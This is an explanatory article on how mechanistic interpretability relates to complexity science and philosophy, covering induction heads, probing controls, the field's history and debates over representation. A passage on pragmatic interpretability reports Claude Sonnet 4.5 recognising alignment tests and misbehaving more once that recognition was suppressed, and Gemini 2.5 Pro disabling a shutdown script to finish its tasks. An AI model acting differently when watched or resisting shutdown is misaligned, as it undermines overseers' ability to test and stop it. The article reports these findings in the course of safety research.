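# Interdisciplinary and disciplinary approaches to understanding AI: mechanistic interpretability, complex systems and philosophy

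## What is the dispute about, and what does each field study?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Several fields study how neural networks come to behave as they do. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the parts and causal steps inside a trained network that produce its outputs. Complexity science and the physics of learning look for regularities at the level of the whole system. Philosophy examines the concepts researchers use and their standards for what counts as an explanation. Researchers disagree about how closely these fields should work together. Some hold that interpretability cannot solve its own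 problems without the other fields. Others think it will advance fastest if its specialists first agree on methods and tests.

### Why a network is hard to understand

A researcher with a copy of a model can read every number in it, including the weights, which fix how strongly each part of the network acts on the next, and the activations, the intermediate results produced as the model runs. These numbers are hard to understand because nobody chose the weights. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. The resulting abilities come with no documentation. In one case they cite, a small network learned clock-style addition, where the count starts again from zero after a fixed number. The network used a method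 based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, whereas people would add and carry. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) grant that a whole model could in principle be written as a single enormous mathematical function, but they argue that this would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. One can see how a mechanical clock works by opening the case and watching, but an accurate description of a network ("it predicts the next token", "it multiplies matrices") leaves open which causal pathways lead from a given input to its output. Millière and Buckner use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for treating such a description as if it settled that question.

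### One ability, three questions

Given the sequence "ABABA", a language model will usually continue with "B". The letters can stand for any tokens, including random ones, so the model cannot rely on an answer memorised during training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports the same ability in ordinary prose. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing the name "Dursley" once it had occurred. They also became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

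A circuit researcher wants to know which components do this. Most current language models are transformers, which contain attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Olsson and colleagues describe a pair of heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the position after it, so the activity at each B also records the preceding A. The second, which they named the induction head, works at the final A. It matches the current token against those records, finds the B that followed the earlier A, and raises the probability of B as the next token. The pair has to span two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, a B and a later A share no information at the start.

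The evidence for this account is stronger in small models than in large ones. Olsson and colleagues removed individual heads more than 50,000 times across 34 models. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit the model got from earlier text. Models with one layer gained little from earlier text until the researchers changed the design so that a single head could also use the preceding token. The researchers had no removal tests for their largest models, and they describe the evidence there as mainly correlational.

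A complexity scientist would ask when and why the ability forms. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) wrote *Large Language Models and Emergence* from the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems. They say their field looks for coarse-grained descriptions, which replace many detailed variables with a few and still predict the system's behaviour. Their example is fluid dynamics, which leaves out the position and momentum of every molecule and keeps bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass.

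Something similar turns out to be possible for "ABABA". Olsson and colleagues had found that the ability arrives abruptly, in their models between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for what fixes the moment. They varied the batch size B (how many sequences the model processes before each adjustment of its weights) and the context size C (how many tokens each sequence holds). The number of training tokens N at which induction heads form then follows a short formula:

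N ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

For batches of 16 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The formula has no terms for heads, layers or weights. Aoyama and colleagues attribute the ability to repeated pairs of tokens in the training text. Sequences of 16 tokens or fewer contain few such repeats, and models trained on them formed no induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the training examples that contribute most are spread evenly over training, even though the ability appears suddenly. The mechanism kept developing even when the experimenters masked 95% of the examples in the critical window. This suggests that the ability appears when a slow accumulation reaches a threshold, not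 because a particular batch of data triggers it.

The circuit account and the whole-system account do not fit together neatly. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) follows three models of about a billion parameters through training. In all three, the ability appears early, but the heads that carry it out change afterwards, and some of the dominant ones lose the pattern altogether. Any list of the heads responsible therefore applies only to a particular point in training.

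A philosopher would ask what counts as explaining the completion. Saying that "the model continues patterns" only describes it again. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from a group based mainly at the University of Copenhagen, uses the notion of mechanistic explanation from the philosophy of science. Such an explanation identifies parts and activities whose organisation produces the phenomenon, and so indicates how one could change it. The two-head account meets this description, at least for small models. The formula does not, because it identifies no parts. It explains a case by bringing it under an empirical regularity, which Millière and Buckner distinguish from mechanistic explanation. Yet the formula also indicates how to change something, because a different batch size changes when the ability appears. And if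 the heads change while the ability stays, it is unclear whether the model still has the same mechanism. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and hold that the useful level of description depends on the purpose. For example, switching the ability off requires knowing the heads, but the formula may be enough for planning a training run.

The questions are easier to sort by field than the researchers are. Aoyama and colleagues work in a linguistics department, and Olsson and colleagues both found the induction heads and documented the abrupt change in training.

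### The basic technical terms

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network encodes, or the internal pattern that encodes it. Williams and colleagues note that researchers use the word in both senses, often without saying which. In the example, the property is "the previous token was A", and the pattern is the activity at the B that carries that information. The pattern is seldom a single neuron, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are particular mixtures of activity across many neurons. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a pattern a feature only if it predicts the presence of the concept and affects what the model does.

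A *circuit* is a group of connected components that researchers propose as the mechanism for one behaviour. Formally, it is a part of the network's computational graph, where the nodes are heads, layers or features and the links are the flow of information between them. The two heads in the "ABABA" example form a circuit. Barez and colleagues observe that a circuit in a larger model is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, partly because such models often have several routes to the same output.

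A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read specific information from a network's internal activity. For example, they could record the activity at many positions in a text, label each with the token that came before, and test whether the probe can recover the label on new text. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. The probe may also learn to perform the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network, so careful researchers train the same probe on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones.

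*Activation patching* tests whether part of a network causally affects its output. The researcher replaces that part's activity on one input with its activity on another and measures how the output changes. To test the induction head, one could run the model on "ACACA", save the head's output at the last position, and insert it while the model processes "ABABA". If the prediction shifts from B towards C, the head's output affects the completion. The size of the effect is the drop in a score, such as the model's preference for B over C, after the patch.

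A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that rewrites a model's activity as a few active features out of many. It expands the activity into a much longer list of numbers, then reconstructs the original from that list as closely as it can. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the total activity in the list, so most entries stay at zero for any given token. Researchers then collect the texts that activate an entry and guess from them what it stands for. Unlike a probe, which needs a property chosen in advance, a sparse autoencoder can find properties that nobody thought to look for. Researchers have applied the method to attention layers and found features that match induction behaviour. Based on this and related work, Barez and colleagues treat induction heads as parts of wider circuits.

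### What "belonging together" could mean

The vocabulary for work between fields comes largely from the National Academies' research policy report *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research* (2005). The report describes disciplines as bodies of specialised knowledge; in practice a discipline also has its own training and standards of evidence. Its chapter *The Drivers of Interdisciplinary Research* distinguishes multidisciplinary from interdisciplinary research, which people often confuse. In multidisciplinary research each discipline makes a separate contribution, as when a geologist supports an archaeological dig. Interdisciplinary research integrates concepts, methods or data from several disciplines to solve problems beyond the scope of one, and is "not just pasting two disciplines together to create one product". The chapter also describes a more modest practice, borrowing, in which one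 discipline adopts another's technique, as biologists did with electron microscopy.

The claim that interpretability, complexity science and philosophy belong together comes in at least four strengths:

1. Researchers should read and criticise one another's work. A philosopher might object, for instance, that a successful probe does not show that a model uses the information.
2. They should borrow one another's methods. Interpretability already does so: sparse autoencoders descend from sparse coding, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s to study how the visual cortex represents images.
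3. They should design experiments jointly. For "ABABA", they would settle before any test what result would show that a model keeps the same mechanism while its heads change, and at which points in training to look.
4. They should merge into one field, with common training, journals and criteria of success. Biochemistry went this way, from an activity between disciplines to a university department of its own.

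Much of the case for cooperation does not involve merging the fields. Williams and colleagues recommend reading groups and comments on drafts. Their more ambitious proposals include philosophers in residence at interpretability laboratories, jointly supervised students and joint papers. They describe philosophy as a partner with complementary strengths, which assumes that it remains a distinct field.

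### The case for specialists

On the opposing view, a science advances when its members share methods, criteria of success and baselines (simple alternatives that any new method has to beat). Interpretability does not yet have enough of these. Barez and colleagues report that studies of the same behaviour use incompatible measures, present selected examples, and often omit comparisons with simpler techniques. They consider common protocols and benchmarks necessary for the field to become "a cumulative scientific discipline". A researcher who agrees may reasonably see new partner disciplines as a distraction, since each would add more concepts and criteria of success to a field that cannot yet compare its own results.

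The history of the "ABABA" example gives this view some support. Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by a repeatable test, which feeds the model a random sequence twice and measures how much attention the head gives to the token that followed the current one the first time. Aoyama and colleagues used the same score three years later, so their formula applies to the same thing the earlier study found.

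Better agreement on how to score induction heads would not, however, settle which of two abilities should be called in-context learning, or whether one explanation should cover both. Olsson and colleagues used the term for a model's use of earlier text, which they measured by how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Many others use it for the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples, and Aoyama and colleagues cite work that traces this ability to a different set of heads.

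Specialists can object that they are able to sort out such matters themselves. Williams and colleagues grant that scientists can contribute to the philosophy of their own field, but reply that doing it well takes training and knowledge of the literature, and that people who don't have to work on technical implementation are often better placed to question how a problem has been framed. They also concede that many philosophers lack the technical knowledge to be useful. Outsiders need years to acquire that knowledge, and insiders spend hours teaching them, which is a real drawback of cooperation.

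A researcher can accept criticism, borrowing and joint experiments between fields while rejecting a merger, and this position is compatible with the demand for common tests. The harder disagreements are about how often joint experiments are worth the effort and whose criteria to use in judging their success.

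## How did research on the insides of neural networks divide into separate communities?

Since about 2021, the people who study the insides of language models have formed two communities, which use much the same methods but have had different conferences, funders and reading lists. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount how this split happened and attribute it to accident. Both sides of the debate over interdisciplinary research can cite this history. The newer community repeated mistakes that the older one had already corrected, which supports reading outside one's own community. But it also produced a new kind of analysis while working largely on its own.

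### NLP interpretability before 2021

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with human language. Its older systems relied on features that experts designed by hand, such as a word's part of speech. Neural networks learned their own features and performed better, but it was unclear what they had learned. From about 2016, NLP researchers published focused studies of linguistic structure inside these networks. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) describes much of this work as an attempt to find out how the networks captured the older linguistic concepts.

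In October 2018 three researchers organised BlackboxNLP, a workshop at one of the main conferences in natural language processing (NLP). It drew 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups, according to the organisers' report, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019). They wanted participants to draw on psychology, linguistics and neuroscience as well as machine learning, so the community had interdisciplinary aims early on. Giulianelli and colleagues won the best paper prize. They trained a probe to read from a network's internal states whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. When they adjusted those states to correct the probe's mistakes, the network's own predictions improved. Some NLP researchers were therefore already intervening on networks as well as reading from them. In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics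 (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences, gave interpretability its own conference track.

### A term from computer vision

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in computer vision research, and it first appeared publicly in a series of posts that he and other OpenAI researchers began in March 2020. Computer vision dominated machine learning at the time, and the usual way to explain an image classifier was a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the output. Several studies had cast doubt on these maps, and Olah has said he wanted a name that would distinguish circuit analysis from them. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider circuit analysis new and important within computer vision.

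In 2021, after some of the circuits researchers had moved to Anthropic, the group began studying language models. They compared the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The aims and methods of this work continued what NLP researchers were already doing with attention heads, neurons and probes, but the new community mostly did not join those researchers. Many of its members came to the field from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether, because they believed language models might threaten humanity's existence and that understanding them better would reduce the danger.

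Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their research on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, because findings might speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the newcomers may have mistaken NLP researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest, when many NLP researchers did not know the new community existed.

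### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways in which researchers now use the label:

1. In the *narrow technical* sense, mechanistic research explains a network's behaviour through causal mechanisms among its internal parts. Tests of inputs and outputs alone do not count. Nor does a correlation between internal activity and some property of the text.
2. In the *broad technical* sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals. An ordinary probing study counts.
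3. In the *narrow cultural* sense, it is any research from the community that grew up around the circuits work, whatever its method.
4. In the *broad cultural* sense, it is any research on AI interpretability, especially of language models.

The two-head account of "ABABA" is their example of the narrow technical sense. Some researchers want an even stricter definition, under which an explanation has to cover the whole causal path from input to output. The induction head would then be only part of an explanation. Researchers would also have to show how the model recognises the repeating pattern, and how attending to the earlier B leads it to predict B.

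The cultural senses are harder to apply consistently. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote in a 2022 guide that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. He classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to a 2022 paper on editing language models, but classed the paper itself as non-mechanistic. Two other groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

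### What separation cost: the case of probing

By 2018 researchers had used probes to find parts of speech, word order and much else in trained networks. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, ran the same kind of probe on an untrained network with random weights. With all the labelled data, about 50,000 sentences, the untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the best trained one on parts of speech, and within 8 on a finer grammatical labelling with more than a thousand tags.

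Zhang and Bowman suspected that the random, untrained network only passed on information about which words were nearby, and that the probe memorised which combinations of words went with which tags. Two further results supported this. With only 1% of the labelled data, which left the probe little to memorise, the untrained network did worse than every trained one, and worse even than giving each word its most frequent tag. When the probe had to name the neighbouring words instead of the tags, the untrained network beat all the trained ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe write in their summary of the literature that many badly designed probes appeared to extract more from random embeddings (the numbers by which a network represents words) than from trained ones. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments this was true for identifying nearby words, but the best trained networks still did better on grammar.

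Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned the warning into a routine test. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always be tag 12, for instance. No network could have learned these tags from text, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They called a probe's lead on the real task over this control task its selectivity:

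selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

Their results for part-of-speech tags in ELMo, a language model of the time, were as follows (in percent, with selectivity in percentage points):

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

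The three probes look equally good on the real tags, but the large one can memorise almost anything, so its success is weak evidence of what ELMo encodes. The test can also change a conclusion about the network. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

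NLP researchers then argued about the test. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need baselines but objects to the design of the control task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best solution is therefore to memorise each word's tag, and the task is not much like natural language.

People who entered the field after 2021 could easily miss all this, because popular guides to mechanistic interpretability began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many of the old criticisms, including the lack of causal evidence, also apply to the newer community's linear probes and sparse autoencoders. NLP researchers complained in public. In 2023 Jacob Andreas joked on social media that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov,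 a founder of BlackboxNLP, praised a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling models' representations, but said it ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, that work included direct precedents and better baselines.

Both the complaints and the history come from the older community. Saphra presented work at the first BlackboxNLP. Saphra and Wiegreffe do not estimate how much effort the duplication wasted, but the underlying problem has returned. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* for 2026 announces a special track on reproducibility, because recent studies suggest that popular methods can give plausible-looking explanations even of networks with random weights. A separate Reproducibility Challenge encourages entrants to check published results against random and trivial baselines.

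By 2026 control tasks had spread to mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues explain them, with the formula above, in their survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to a problem that did not exist in 2019. Its probes predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state comes. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main experiments did better than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

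### What the newcomers added

NLP researchers had already described what individual attention heads do, and had tested some of them causally. Olsson and colleagues explained how a pair of heads works together, and Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that this went beyond the earlier studies. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist, writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the discovery also led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer.

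The new community also brought people and money. A mentoring programme called MATS became a main way in for people from outside machine learning, and charities linked to effective altruism gave millions of dollars in grants. Forums let researchers publish quickly. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says the number of researchers grew from a handful to hundreds in five years. Researchers already working on the subject benefited too, because students and funders became interested in work for which some of them had struggled to find an audience.

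The newcomers could have started circuit analysis within the older field, since they had the idea before they came to language and might have brought it to BlackboxNLP. The older field also had many of the methods they needed, including interventions on internal states and, by 2020, activation patching. But it had less reason to look at behaviour like "ABABA", because its researchers mostly asked how networks represent concepts that linguists already had names for, and copying whatever followed the last occurrence of a token is not one of these. A newcomer with an NLP supervisor might well have ended up with a project on syntax. This difference in interests was not absolute, though, as performance on simplified and formal languages was one of the main themes at the first BlackboxNLP. Having separate questions, and somewhere to publish the answers, probably helped circuit analysis develop.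 It is much harder to see how ignorance of the older literature helped, since knowing about control tasks, for example, would not have stopped anyone from tracing a circuit.

The newer community has argued about this too. Stephen Casper, a safety researcher who posts as scasper, accepted in one exchange that putting old ideas into new terms can be productive, but denied that this excused "redundant work in isolation". He thought the safety community's work on why single neurons respond to several unrelated things had caused lasting confusion and made the community more insular.

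### The venues converge

From 2023 the newer community published more at academic conferences, and many NLP researchers began to call their own work mechanistic. In 2024 the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted 93 papers. In 2025 BlackboxNLP listed mechanistic interpretability first among its topics. One of its few talks, co-authored by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, presented software for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the workshop's competition on locating circuits and causal variables in language models. Sharkey and colleagues published an agenda of open problems the same year, with co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, safety organisations and several universities.

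The two communities still have different main meetings. The second mechanistic interpretability workshop attracted over 600 people in 2025, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. BlackboxNLP received 99 submissions that year, only 24 more than in 2018. Publishing habits also differ. The mechanistic interpretability workshop welcomes work at any stage and publishes no formal proceedings, according to its 2026 announcement, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*. BlackboxNLP also takes unfinished work as short abstracts, but its main papers go into proceedings and cannot appear elsewhere. The ACL has changed a preprint policy that had discouraged mechanistic interpretability researchers from submitting.

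### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Another division has opened over what the research is for. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, contrast two announcements from that spring. Google DeepMind said it was giving mechanistic interpretability lower priority, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The DeepMind team later gave a narrower account, saying it had cut back work on sparse autoencoders after they did worse than hoped on practical tasks.

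In December 2025, the team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer networks and was disappointed with progress towards that aim, including its own. It now asks researchers to start with a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI and choose a "proxy task", a test on today's models that measures progress towards that goal. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model differently, reading its written reasoning or training a probe. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

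The post's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0% on the company's existing alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activity, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. In another example, the DeepMind team did not examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its tasks. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions, and once the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, it always complied. According to the post, such work is no longer mechanistic interpretability, but whether it counts is unimportant.

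Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a personal defence of the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares this to using a proper debugger instead of scattering print statements through a program and guessing from what they show. His other main argument is that the most advanced systems will probably differ greatly from current models, and that a safety method is more likely to carry over to them, or at least to give warning before it fails, if researchers know why it works.

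Gao also argues that progress towards full understanding can be measured. Researchers can test whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and make the test steadily stricter. A well-known circuit from 2022 for one simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it did this by training new models designed to be easier to interpret, so the comparison is not exact. Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures available.

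A commenter on Gao's post questions the goal of ambitious interpretability, arguing that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a complete answer to one question would require proof that no hidden structure elsewhere overturns it. If the aim is only a more reliable answer than simpler methods give, the commenter sees little reason to call it ambitious. The pragmatists have critics too, including a commenter on the DeepMind post who doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be useful for. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that when interpretability has to compete with simpler methods on the measures used to judge those methods, only work that scores well survives, whether or not it improves understanding.

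The third mechanistic interpretability workshop, planned for July 2026, built its programme around this debate. The two camps also have different reasons to look to other fields. Gao lists two mathematical approaches with links to physics among the promising routes to full understanding: singular learning theory, which might explain why trained models generalise, and computational mechanics, which might explain how they represent beliefs. A workshop in 2026 focused on statistical physics for ambitious interpretability. The DeepMind team would also welcome methods from singular learning theory, as long as they verifiably work on a proxy task.

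## What do philosophers say interpretability is missing?

Ambitious and pragmatic researchers disagree about how much of a network they need to understand, but both describe their findings in terms of mechanisms, features and, in safety work, deception. Williams and colleagues think the field needs to use these terms more carefully. Their paper, revised in November 2026, discusses three open problems: how to divide a network into parts, how to tell what a part represents, and how to detect deception from a model's internals. They argue that philosophers already have distinctions that would change what researchers look for in each case.

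### Studying a network like an organism

Philosophers of science understand mechanistic explanations as having nested levels. The heart is a component of the mechanism that circulates blood, and it has its own mechanism of muscle and valves. Similarly, the induction head that completes "ABABA" is a component of a two-head circuit, and it contains smaller operations that select which earlier token to attend to and determine what to copy from it. What counts as a part depends on the phenomenon the researcher set out to explain.

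In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), the philosophers Kästner and Crook argue that once AI systems are complex enough, researchers should investigate them with the strategies of the life sciences. They contrast this with most research on "explainable AI", which offers separate techniques for separate situations, such as highlighting the parts of an input that most affected one decision. Their example of what such techniques miss is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label would show that it mattered but not why. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that responded to both images and text, which explained the mistake and made similar ones predictable.

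Three of the strategies are central to Kästner and Crook's account. *Decomposition* breaks a phenomenon into sub-functions, *localisation* assigns a sub-function to a part of the system, and *recomposition* rebuilds the system from what researchers have learned. They illustrate these with the work of Chris Olah's team on InceptionV1, an image classifier. The team generated images that strongly activated individual neurons in the first five layers, and used them to sort the neurons into families, such as line detectors and curve detectors. It then followed the connections from the curve detectors back towards the input, and found that simple edge filters combine into rough lines, which build lines and early curves, which build curves. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe what it does.

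To rule out the rival explanation that the neurons recognised a limited set of curved objects, the team also tested artificial curves with different fills and colours, and these still activated the neurons. Finally, one team member set a network's weights by hand so that it followed the same steps, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false.

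The example covers the early layers of one image classifier. Kästner and Crook accept that such work takes much more money and labour than applying a ready-made technique, and may be worth doing only where the stakes are high. They also accept that some networks may not divide neatly into parts with distinct functions. They see this as a matter of degree, and think researchers can find out how far a network divides only by trying.

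### Does a network have one correct set of parts?

In 2023 Anthropic researchers trained sparse autoencoders of several sizes on the activity of one small language model. The autoencoder with 512 entries had a single feature (here, an internal pattern) for base64, which encodes computer data as letters and digits. The one with 4,096 entries had three base64 features. One was active mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on strings that decode to ordinary text. The one with 16,384 entries had many more. The researchers called this *feature splitting*.

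If the model has one correct set of features, these lists cannot all be right. The Anthropic team conjectured that an autoencoder of unlimited size would return the true features, and that smaller ones return a summary of them. But a larger autoencoder does not always get closer to the true features. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, cites Leo Gao's observation that a large enough autoencoder could learn one entry for every piece of data. Such a list would reproduce the model's activity without explaining it.

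If the useful level of description depends on the purpose, as Williams and colleagues argue, splitting is to be expected. A researcher needs only the single base64 feature to tell whether the model recognises base64 at all, but needs the finer features to explain its exact predictions. For example, after a digit the model predicts something other than a digit, because the program that cuts text into tokens would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. Researchers can see this pattern with the separate digit feature but not with the single base64 feature.

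Even under this pluralism, a decomposition can be wrong. Suppose, to adapt an example from *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, that a model represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. An autoencoder with spare capacity could learn nine entries, one for each combination, instead of six. The nine entries would describe the activity just as accurately, but they would give no reason to expect that changing a single direction turns every red shape blue, and an experimenter can check whether it does.

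A decomposition can also fail to serve a researcher's purpose, even if it is useful for other things. Because training keeps most entries inactive, two properties that often occur together may get a joint entry. If "deception in an exam" gets one, the general "deception" entry may stay inactive during exams, and a monitor that relies on the general entry would miss deception in exams.

In both examples, once the researcher has chosen a purpose, facts about the model determine which explanation suits it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the related argument that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, and that an explanation's faithfulness to a model is well defined. If so, a coarse explanation and a fine one may both fit a model, while others are neither faithful nor useful. But pluralists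 need to state the purpose before they see the results, since almost any list of features will suit some purpose chosen afterwards. Pluralism also doesn't help when two accounts at the same level, offered for the same purpose, contradict each other.

### What does a pattern represent?

Philosophers who study representation distinguish the *vehicle*, the internal state that represents something, from the *content*, which is what it represents. A map's lines are the vehicle, and the territory they depict is the content. Iwan Williams, lead author of *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommended the distinction to AI researchers in a 2024 post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* He uses it to separate two senses of "feature" that leading papers mix. One paper from 2020 describes features as "connected by weights", which only makes sense for vehicles. The same paper also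 describes neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are contents.

Moving between the two senses can lead to a wrong conclusion. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained an autoencoder with 34 million entries on the activity of the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and found an entry that was active when the model was being sycophantic. One might reason as follows:

1. The model has a feature for sycophancy.
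2. Features are what a model represents.
3. Therefore the model represents sycophancy.

In the first step "feature" means an internal pattern, and in the second it means the property that the pattern stands for. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. The entry may track a disposition of the model, just as a doctor's instrument might track nervousness in a patient who is not thinking about being nervous. This matters for safety because the conclusion suggests that the model is somewhat aware of flattering the user, which the evidence does not show.

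Philosophers mostly rely on two principles to determine what an internal state represents, which Chalmers calls information and use. Under the information principle, a state represents cats if it reliably occurs when there are cats, and probes are based on this idea. Under the use principle, a state represents cats if it drives behaviour directed at cats, so researchers amplify the state and see whether the model starts to talk about them. Neither principle seems to be enough alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves several possible answers about what a state represents.

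Williams and colleagues recommend the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who turned such principles into practical advice on choosing probes and interventions. Harding argues that one established method of removing information from a network's activity cannot distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from other content that merely accompanies it. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, warns against expecting a single kind of vehicle, since a network may use several, and distinguishes what the weights store from what the activations carry. Chalmers makes a similar distinction for beliefs. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. A network's equivalent of this standing belief would be in its weights, while an active judgement would be in its activations.

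A commenter on Williams's post doubted that the distinction between vehicle and content causes the most trouble. In the commenter's view, a subtler distinction is between features that researchers find by their statistical properties and features that they find by their effect on the whole computation. The sycophancy example shows that the philosophers' distinction has practical consequences, but the commenter has a point. Both kinds of feature are vehicles, so separating vehicle from content does not help a researcher who has confused the two kinds.

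### From concepts to beliefs and goals

Much of the work on features looks for concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers argues that researchers also need to find propositions, which whole sentences express and which can be true or false, because the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active whether a model is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They also need to find the model's attitude to each proposition. A model that believes a certain group is often refused loans may be well informed, but a model that has this as a goal is dangerous. Belief, desire and credence (the probability someone assigns to a proposition) are examples of *propositional attitudes*, and Chalmers calls the attempt to explain AI systems in these terms *propositional interpretability*.

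His long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. Chalmers finds that existing methods could supply parts of such a log:

| Method | What it contributes | What is missing |
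|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, which uses activation patching to locate a fact | Finds the layers that matter most for one fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location | Handles one fact at a time and has not been extended to goals |
| Probes | Read whether a given proposition is true, such as whether a black piece is on a certain square in the board game Othello | Need training for each proposition, with known answers; no obvious extension to goals |
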